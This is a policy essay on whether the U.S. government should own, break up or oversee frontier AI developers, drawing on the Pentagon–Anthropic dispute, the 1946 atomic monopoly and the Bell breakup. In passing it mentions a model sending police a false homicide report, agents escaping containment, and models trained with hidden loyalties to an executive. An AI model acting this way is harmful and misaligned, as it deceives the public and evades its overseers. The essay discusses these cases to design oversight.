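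The collapse hasn't happened. Anthropic listed in November at about $2 trillion, ten times the $200 billion research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages, so buying it now would be very expensive. A takeover after a crash would be cheaper, but it might not keep the staff. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on civil-service terms, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000, half of what Anthropic advertises for some entry-level jobs. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 over the dismissal of Sam Altman. After a crash, though, researchers would have fewer other places to work, which is the best reason to think the plan could work.

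On the left, Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shares Senator Sanders's view that the public created AI's raw material, and argues that any bailout should end in public ownership. The journalist Spencer Ackerman also called for nationalisation in the online publication Zeteo in October 2026. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper published at Vanderbilt University, instead recommends that Congress respond to a crash by separating lines of business, regulating digital utilities and creating a new agency.

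Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, would stop well short of nationalisation. They see public shareholdings as a way for people to influence how a few companies change work and public debate. They point out that governments own all or part of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, which they say has helped keep jobs from moving abroad. They object that the public had almost no part in the Intel deal. This is a good argument for a debate, but a stake without votes, like the one in Intel, would not give the public the influence Wilkins and Tucker want.

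### Thierer's case against state control

Adam Thierer rejects all of these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market research group. He argues that both "hard" nationalisation (outright government ownership) and "soft" forms (such as shareholdings and profit-sharing partnerships) rest on the mistaken idea that AI is too important to leave to competition. In his view, companies discover what works through trial and error, whereas a government that owned AI systems would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

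This argument is persuasive against a government takeover of every leading developer, but much less so against a 5 per cent non-voting stake, whose holder does not choose any technology. The danger of such a stake is favouritism. DeHaven compares the government to a referee who has money on one of the teams. Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Quartz that a state with money in a company tends to give it more support, which would make it hard for even a small stake to stay passive.

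### How the Pentagon used its leverage over Anthropic

The best evidence of how an American government treats an AI developer that defies it comes from a dispute with Anthropic, a company in which it owned no shares. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had no technical means of enforcing these terms, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it.

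In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and shut it out of government work. Or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

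Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began cutting off access to Claude.

The lost contract was worth $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is $50 million every six months, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic was far more dangerous to the company, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to the military. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which they had invested in and supplied. Because cloud computing is concentrated in a few companies, the government had more power over Anthropic through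 its suppliers than as its customer.

#### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had relied on a law that lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description, and that the law gave him no authority over contractors' unrelated business. She also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Dario Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

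A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. Two of the three judges held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

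The second ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

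### Whether state control would concentrate power further

Libertarians and safety researchers who worry about coups object to all the stronger forms of state control for the same reason. A president already commands the army and the intelligence agencies, and one who also controlled the best AI could have more power than any company executive.

The Anthropic dispute partly supports this objection. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, explain its reasons in public and go to court because the government did not own it. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, an official could have removed the restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by internal order, and the public might never have known. Those are among the tools that would be most useful to a leader who wanted to stay in office illegally.

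Private ownership was still a weak check. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Competition usually limits what a company can do to its customers, but here it made one company's refusal easier for the government to ignore. A refusal by every developer would have been much harder to get around, but if they had coordinated it, they might have faced an antitrust case for an illegal boycott.

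Hegseth made a democratic argument, writing that the president and the American people should decide what the military does, "not unelected tech executives". This is close to Meredith Whittaker's objection to private control of AI, and it has some force because nobody elected Amodei. But it does not follow that the executive branch should have unrestricted use of the technology. Congress has a better claim than Hegseth or Amodei to decide when the military may use autonomous weapons, and a law would bind every supplier and every later president until Congress changed it.

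The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting a president own or command AI developers, but a weak one for the present arrangement, in which a president who holds no shares in a developer could still threaten its business with its main suppliers.

### Keeping public ownership away from the president

Kalash would put any public stake in a separate fund, outside the ministries that regulate, buy or use AI. The fund would have few votes or none, and any directors it appointed would be independent, with a narrow financial mandate. The company would get no protection from antitrust or safety law and no promise of a rescue. In return for public support, it might have to keep essential public services running if it failed, and deposit its safety documents with a third party in advance.

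Non-voting shares are the simplest protection. A president who gained control of the fund would gain money but could not give the company orders. This also makes it less important that the fund's managers are independent, which helps because a president might be able to dismiss them. The disadvantage is that the public gets no say either, and Wilkins and Tucker wanted public ownership in order to give it one. No design fully escapes this trade-off, because the votes that would let a public body stop a dangerous model would also let anyone who captured that body demand a model loyal to them.

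A golden share is a possible compromise, because its holder can block certain decisions but cannot order the company to do anything. A veto over releases could delay a dangerous model but could not make engineers train a model to favour the president. The company would still want to please whoever held the veto, however. Under U.S. Steel's charter, the power of consent belongs to Trump or someone he chooses while he is president, and to two government departments afterwards. For an AI developer, dividing the veto between bodies that do not answer to the same person would be safer.

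Congress could hold some of this power itself by forbidding the government to acquire voting shares in an AI developer, or to increase its stake, unless a new law allows the purchase. The president would then need a majority in both chambers before gaining any control, and the ban would remain if Congress did nothing. Congress cannot give a committee a veto over the fund, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overrule an executive decision.

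Schneier and Sanders propose, mainly for economic reasons, that cities and states own the data centres. This would be another safeguard, because a president who controlled the national laboratory would still need computers owned by cities and states. The protection would be incomplete, since the federal government could threaten to withhold money from them.

Rules about shares would not have helped Anthropic in 2026, because the government used its power as a customer. The two courts reached different results partly because one law requires an "adversary" and the other covers "any person". Congress could narrow the second law so that a supplier's openly stated restrictions are not grounds for a ban, and the Pentagon could still decline to buy a model whose terms it disliked.

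## Two precedents: the atomic energy monopoly and the breakup of the Bell telephone system

The United States has tried both public ownership and a breakup before. In 1946 Congress made the government the only legal owner of the material for atomic bombs, and in 1984 an antitrust settlement broke up the Bell System, the company that ran most of the country's telephones. People who want the government to lead AI development often cite the atomic programme, while critics of the large technology companies cite the Bell breakup.

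### Public ownership of bomb material

An atomic bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, fissile materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all such material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Private owners were entitled to compensation. The Commission could distribute material to researchers and hospitals, but never enough to build a weapon.

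The government had built the industry itself, so the Act was hardly nationalisation in the usual sense. It mainly moved the plants, weapons and contracts of the wartime Manhattan Project from the Army to a civilian body. Companies could still run the plants under contract, subject to frequent inspections.

Congress took control of knowledge as well as material. It abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and gave inventors 60 days to report such inventions. For peaceful uses, the Commission could license an important patent to others at a reasonable royalty, even without the owner's consent. All data about making weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power were secret until the Commission judged publication safe. This rule had no exception for discoveries made without government help. Anyone who passed on such data to injure the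 United States could face the death penalty.

The Act also limited the Commission's own power. The president needed the Senate's consent to appoint its five members and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds as in Senator Sanders's AI bill. A joint committee of 18 members of Congress had a right to be "fully and currently informed" about the Commission's work. Before the Commission could license a new commercial use of atomic energy, it had to report to Congress and wait 90 days, which gave Congress time to pass a law against it. Such waiting periods are still lawful, unlike the one-chamber veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*.

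The Commission also had to refuse any licence that might foster a monopoly, or attach conditions to it, in consultation with the attorney general. The same section required licensees to meet safety standards, so Congress saw no need to choose between competition and safety. The competition rule had little practical effect at first, because the government owned nearly everything worth monopolising.

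### What the monopoly achieved and what it cost

No private group in the United States has built an atomic bomb. Public ownership helped prevent this, though few companies could have afforded the enormous plants required.

The monopoly did much less to stop other countries from building atomic bombs. Soviet spies had obtained important details of the bomb before Congress passed the Act, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Congress cut off most cooperation with Britain, which had helped to develop the first bombs, but Britain then built one alone and tested it in 1952.

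Civilian custody of the weapons did not last. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military had custody of nearly all of them from the Eisenhower administration onward, but could not use them without the president's authority. The Act set no rules for their use. Congress had kept a dangerous technology away from companies and, at first, from generals, but it left the most important decision, whether to use the weapons, to the president alone.

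The Commission used secrecy to protect itself as well as the country. In 1947 an official told staff to withhold documents about experiments on people if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Doctors had injected some patients with plutonium, and most of the public learned the details only in the 1990s. In 1954 the Commission revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and had opposed rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department annulled that decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. A government laboratory with the only frontier AI models could exclude its best-informed critics in the same way.

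### One agency as promoter and regulator

Congress opened the industry to private reactors in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Companies could own a reactor under licence, but the fuel remained government property until the law changed again in 1964. One purpose of the 1954 act was to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy, as far as safety and national defence allowed.

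The Commission therefore had to persuade companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe. A strict safety decision could delay the industry the Commission was supposed to create. The Commission moved its regulatory staff to a separate site in 1963, and in 1973 asked Congress to separate the two jobs by law. Congress agreed in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* that the separation was in the public interest.

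President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work the following January, according to the government historians Wellock and Boyle (2025). A different agency took over research and later became part of the Energy Department. Congress had taken 20 years to end a conflict it created in 1954. *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, a law journal article, raised the question of whether the new regulator would guard the public interest, since separation removes only one source of bias. Industry can still influence a regulator that has no duty to promote it.

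The joint committee in Congress had a similar weakness. Its members were well informed, but critics thought they had become champions of nuclear power, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

Sanders's commission would have a similar conflict, because it would both hold the public's AI shares and be responsible for safety. If the government owned an AI developer outright, a regulator who blocked a model would be blocking the government's own product. Kalash's proposal to keep public shareholdings outside the ministries that regulate AI would avoid the Atomic Energy Commission's mistake.

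### Free patents without a breakup

The atomic energy monopoly relied on private contractors, including Bell. Bell's research arm, Bell Labs, operated the Sandia laboratory, which developed nuclear weapons. This military connection later helped Bell in court.

Bell was a regulated private monopoly. In 1956 its parent company, AT&T, owned or controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made more than 90 per cent of telephone equipment and sold it to Bell's operating companies.

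The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department helped Bell get the case frozen during the Korean War. The defense secretary later wrote that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general asked Bell to suggest concessions that would do it no real injury. Bell offered to license its patents, and its offer became the basis of a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order.

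Under the 1956 decree, Bell had to let almost anyone use its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. Bell also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, but it kept Western Electric.

Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on these patents by counting later patents that cited them. They took 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 and compared them with 70,180 others of the same age, in the same technical class and with the same number of earlier citations. The two groups followed the same trend until 1954. Between 1955 and 1960, each Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year from other companies without the decree, and the decree added about 0.020:

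0.020 ÷ 0.115 ≈ 17%

Young, small companies and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32 per cent more after the decree, while other companies cited them only 6 per cent more. Four large companies that already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell did not change how often they cited its patents. This makes it more likely that the decree caused the increase, since a general boom in electronics would probably have affected those four companies too.

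However, the decree failed in telecommunications, the market it was meant to open. Citations rose only outside telecommunications, a result that Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirmed in the journal version of the study. A competitor could now copy Bell's telephone equipment for free but had almost nobody to sell it to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other companies' telephones. The free patents were much more useful in other industries, where Bell did not control the customers. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with allowing the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started".

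### The 1984 breakup

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, accusing Bell of using its local networks to shut out competing long-distance companies and equipment makers. The Defense Department and the Reagan administration pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, would accept only a breakup. AT&T agreed to one in January 1982.

On 1 January 1984, seven independent regional companies took over Bell's local networks. AT&T kept the long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment. Most homes still had only one local telephone company. New competition came in the businesses that depended on the local networks, because the owners of those networks no longer had a reason to favour AT&T. The share of their equipment that they bought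 from Western Electric fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimated the breakup's effect on invention by comparing 232 fields of technology where Bell had been active with 6,144 related fields where it had not. American inventors had filed more patents in Bell's fields before the settlement, but the trends in the two groups were similar. From 1982 to 1990, inventors filed 19 per cent more patents in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted, or about 1,065 extra a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 31 per cent, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Patents also covered about 7 per cent more distinct technical approaches, which suggests that Bell had been trying too few.

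Research spending at telecommunications companies outside Bell also rose, from about 4 to about 6 per cent of their sales, which suggests that the extra patents were not just a result of competition leading companies to protect ideas they would have had anyway. When Watzinger and Schnitzer excluded patents in software and data services, because the government had changed its rules in both areas at about this time, the increase in patents was still 16 per cent. They found a similar increase, of 15 per cent, in oil technology after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911.

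Bell's own inventions are harder to assess, because no other company was like it. Watzinger and Schnitzer built a comparison group from IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted so that their combined patents matched Bell's before the settlement. Compared with this group, Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a fall of 24 per cent. But they filed about 16 more influential patents, those in the top tenth for later citations. IBM made up almost half of the comparison for total patents, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day of the Bell settlement. If the end of that case freed IBM to invent more, the study exaggerates Bell's decline.

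A breakup can help partly because a monopolist has little to gain from replacing its own products. A Bell Labs engineer developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared customers would make fewer calls if someone might record them.

This is good evidence that a breakup can increase innovation, but faster innovation may worry safety researchers. The president of Bell Labs said in 1989 that the lab was turning ideas into products about 30 per cent faster because of competition, which was good for telephone users. If a breakup had the same effect on frontier AI, developers would have less time to test each model.

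Even supporters of the Bell breakup are cautious about recommending the remedy. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), by the researchers behind the study, warns that a breakup can be enormously expensive and makes sense only if no cheaper remedy would work.

### Later mergers and the decline of Bell Labs

The seven regional companies began to merge after Congress opened the way for them to enter the long-distance business in 1996. One of them, SBC, bought two others, and in 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its name. It bought another regional company the next year. Two more had become part of Verizon. By the end of 2006 only three groups remained, and the largest again combined local and long-distance service. The mergers did not recreate the old monopoly, because customers could now use mobile phones, cable companies and the internet.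 But a breakup may be temporary without firm merger control afterwards.

Bell Labs also became much less important. AT&T separated most of it into a new company, Lucent, in 1996. Lucent suffered badly when the telecommunications boom collapsed, and Bell Labs now belongs to Nokia. It had produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and some people blame the breakup for ending this kind of research. Regulators had allowed the old monopoly to earn a steady return, so it could fund research that might take decades to become profitable, which is harder for a company with competitors to justify.

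The early record does not support this account. AT&T's research budget grew from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, and about a tenth of the laboratories' budget still went to basic science. But the study of Bell's patents ends in 1990, so it cannot show whether competition gradually weakened the laboratories. The question matters for AI because leading developers also pay for research that rivals can use, including work on safety. A government that broke up one of these developers should be ready to fund that research itself.

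### How far each case resembles AI

The table compares the two industries with frontier AI.

| Feature | Atomic energy, 1946 | Bell, 1984 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material, measured by weight | Local telephone lines | Advanced chips |
| Origin | Government wartime project | Regulated private company | Mostly private companies |
| Ease of copying | Designs could leak, but material was hard to make | Patents easy to share, networks costly to duplicate | Very easy for anyone who has the model's files |
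| Military use | The main purpose | An important contractor | One use among many |
| Division by region | Not useful | Possible for local service | Possible for data centres, not for models |
| Foreign rivals | Soviet bomb within three years | Foreign equipment makers | Chinese developers already close behind |

People who compare AI to atomic energy are usually arguing for speed. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government AI project draws on the same history. But the Manhattan Project was a race to build a weapon, and Congress designed public control only after the project had succeeded. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders instead suggested that superintelligence might need something like the International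 Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes but does not run them.

Taking over AI would cost the government far more than taking over atomic energy did in 1946, because private companies developed AI. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an owner who disputed the government's valuation received half immediately and could sue for the rest. On those terms, the government would have to pay about $1 trillion upfront to take over Anthropic at its listing value of about $2 trillion.

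The Bell breakup divided local telephone networks among regional companies, so it offers little guidance for breaking up a model developer, which has no local networks. A court could give each successor company a copy of the same model, but it would have to divide the researchers and chips among them. Each copy would also have any hidden loyalty present in the original model.

Separating a bottleneck from the businesses that depend on it is a better guide. In AI, this would mean separating cloud computing from models, as Sitaraman and Narechania propose. The benefit might be smaller than in Bell's case, because a developer can choose between several cloud companies, while a long-distance company had to go through Bell to reach most homes. The 1956 decree is also a warning about relying on open-weight models alone, because a small developer may get a model for free and still have to rent computers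 from a competitor and sell through that competitor's marketplace.

The Defense Department helped save Bell from a breakup in 1956 and tried to do so again in 1981. The large cloud companies now sell computing to the military, so a serious attempt to break them up would probably meet similar opposition.

### Whether chips could take the place of fissile material

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because they are physical objects that a government can count and that very few factories make.

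Chips have no equivalent of the minimum amount of material needed for a bomb, however. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, and its builders could not have made do with a tenth of that by waiting ten times as long. AI developers can trade chips for time. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100. Finishing in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would take

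10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

A group with 3,200 chips could do the same work in about two and a half years. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability, while the physics of a bomb stays the same. A limit based on chips would therefore need regular revision, and would be more likely to delay a determined group than to stop it.

Counting chips also does little to stop someone from running a stolen model. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one month and train a dangerous model the next, so an inspector would have to know how the chips were being used as well as where they were.

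Counting chips would be more useful against concentrated power. Anyone who wanted to replace thousands of officials or soldiers with AI would have to keep many chips running all the time. A public register of large data centres and their owners could show how much computing capacity one company or ministry had gathered.

The government could keep such a register without owning the chips. After 1954 it licensed and inspected privately owned reactors, and it could do the same with large data centres. Owning them all would give the president's administration control over who could use AI on a large scale, which is a greater danger than the one a register is meant to reveal. An American register would also miss chips made and used elsewhere. Complete records would need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, the homes of TSMC and ASML, and China has little reason to report its own chips.

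## Measures that both sides support, and where they part

A public register of data centres could help safety officials find dangerous concentrations of computing power and help competition authorities study the market. Some safety advocates and some critics of corporate power have already backed several other measures in bills, lawsuits and public statements. Their disagreements are mostly about who should carry out a measure and how much it should cover.

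### Independent audits

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both offered to admit outside evaluators. Critics also want outsiders to examine the developers, but they don't trust a company to choose a strict examiner. Riekeles and von Thun's commentary for the European Policy Centre welcomed a European proposal for compulsory audits of systemic risks. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

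Congress has considered both private and government auditors for AI developers. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would have a new under-secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators have instead discussed sending government auditors to test the models. Private auditors could match the industry's salaries, but they might go easy on developers that could take their business elsewhere. Government auditors would not depend on developers for business, but they might face pressure from the president. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning private auditors to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry.

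The two sides also want audits to cover different things. The Senate talks concentrate on the gravest dangers, while Riekeles and von Thun also worry about bias, manipulation and arbitrary decisions. A narrow audit would be cheaper and easier to pass, but it would miss an unfair hiring program, as well as a hidden loyalty unless the law required auditors to look for one.

Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. This could also divide the draft's supporters, because states have done much of the enforcement so far and a weak federal audit could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

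### Whistleblowers and models used only inside a company

California's SB 53 is good evidence of agreement because groups from both sides sponsored it, meaning they helped draft and promote the bill. The sponsors were Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work on AI safety, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The law protects whistleblowers, requires some disclosure about internal models and calls for planning a public computing cluster.

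Safety advocates want to hear from employees because outsiders cannot see a dangerous model before its release, while critics want evidence of what executives knew. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, has called for investigations into "what's even really going on behind the curtain", according to IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure*. Insiders can get lawmakers' attention. Dozens of members of Congress promoted AI proposals in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that developers were building systems they could not control.

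SB 53's new protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it mainly protects reports about catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An engineer who discovered that an executive had trained a model to favour the executive's own companies might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. A law meant to prevent seizures of power would protect any employee or contractor who reported a secret change to whose interests a model serves.

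SB 53 also requires large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The exemption protects security details and keeps developers from learning how close their rivals are, since knowing this can make a race more dangerous. But the public then has to trust the officials who read the summaries.

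The federal government introduced its own reporting duty in October, when the president's Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) gives an example of why speed matters. Anthropic disclosed only in October that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide in July. Because the task force answers to the president, the reports should also go to a congressional committee.

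### Legal liability

In November 2026, groups from both sides jointly sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to freeze the development of more advanced models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, which has long campaigned against corporate power, the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI safety, and two other nonprofits. In a joint press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, the Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, objects that companies keep building models they admit they cannot reliably control. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen objects to executives taking risks at the public's expense.

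The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. A freeze would be an unusually broad remedy, and it would not bind developers outside the case. In its own lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida has asked a judge for a narrower order barring new models that lack outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

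Hawley prefers to make companies pay for damage. He has proposed making developers liable for designing AI agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he rejected an antitrust exemption and took no position on whether AI could destroy humanity. His proposal therefore appeals to people who doubt the most extreme warnings.

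Liability works less well as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's shareholders can lose at most $2 trillion, so their expected loss is only $20 billion. They would have no financial reason to spend $50 billion to remove the danger, although the public would gain from it. A small start-up would have even less to lose. Compulsory insurance could help, but the premiums might keep small companies out of the market. Liability also offers almost no protection against a successful coup, since its leaders would control the courts.

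### Wider access to strong models

Both sides can support wider access to computing power, as SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster shows. They agree less about access to the strongest models. 80,000 Hours would share these widely when that is safe and otherwise limit them to several trusted bodies. Riekeles and von Thun cite an open letter in which 1,500 signatories called the case for exclusive corporate control "naïve at best, dangerous at worst".

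A compromise would give vetted researchers, journalists and small companies a right to use a strong model without receiving a copy. The developer could still monitor them and block dangerous requests. If an outside body handled appeals, the developer could not cut users off for criticising or competing with it. But these users would still depend on the developer to keep the model running, and supporters of open-weight models want to end that dependence.

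### The FTC's inquiry into safety incidents

The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition law, but its 2026 inquiry into AI developers uses consumer-protection law. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the inquiry covered OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group the two companies had used to analyse safety incidents. On 14 October the agency sent both companies demands of more than 50 pages each, seeking records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

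A practical advantage of consumer law is that the Federal Trade Commission can use it without proving that a developer is a monopolist. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doesn't appear to think any model developer is one. In August he called competition among them "pretty ferocious" and saw more antitrust risk in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

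The agency must instead show that a practice was deceptive or unfair. Deception may be easier to prove. If a developer had advertised its agents as safely contained while its own records showed repeated escapes, the FTC could compare the advertising with the records. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An attack on another company's computers might not easily meet this test. Ferguson has also read the unfairness power narrowly. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls that Ferguson opposed a 2024 settlement with the maker of a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, arguing that the FTC should not penalise a developer merely because others might misuse its product.

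An FTC settlement could require independent audits without a new law. After data security failures, the FTC has often required companies to undergo outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Khan considers those cases a close analogy. Such an order could require a developer to monitor its agents and let an assessor check the records, but it would not address Google's stake in Anthropic or the price of Nvidia's chips.

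People worried about concentrated power have reason to watch how the FTC uses this authority. Khan doubts that it will seriously investigate chief executives who have private lunches with the president, according to WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate scrutiny. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives on 26 October. This is weak evidence that the agency singled Anthropic out, because a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Still, a president who can dismiss commissioners could encourage them to spare his allies and pursue his critics.

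By early November the agency had taken no formal action against either company, Infobae reports.

### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) combines compulsory testing with a study of public control. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025 and pressed for a vote a year later. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as Switzerland's Apertus model needed.

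The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for seven years. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. Those that did not comply could not release a covered model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would be about 1 per cent of revenue for Anthropic, which took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. A company with $50 million of annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue in 50 days.

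The bill would require the department to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence seems likely to arise. It does not authorise a takeover, so Congress would have to pass another law to allow one. The department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight and suggest ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing.

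The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, as well as loss of control and threats to infrastructure. The definition reflects the concerns of both sides, but the department would learn little about competition between the models' owners by testing the models.

The ban on releasing untested models also would not stop a developer from using one internally, because the bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody. The developer would still have to give the department information about a model it used only internally. An executive planning to seize power might not need to release the model.

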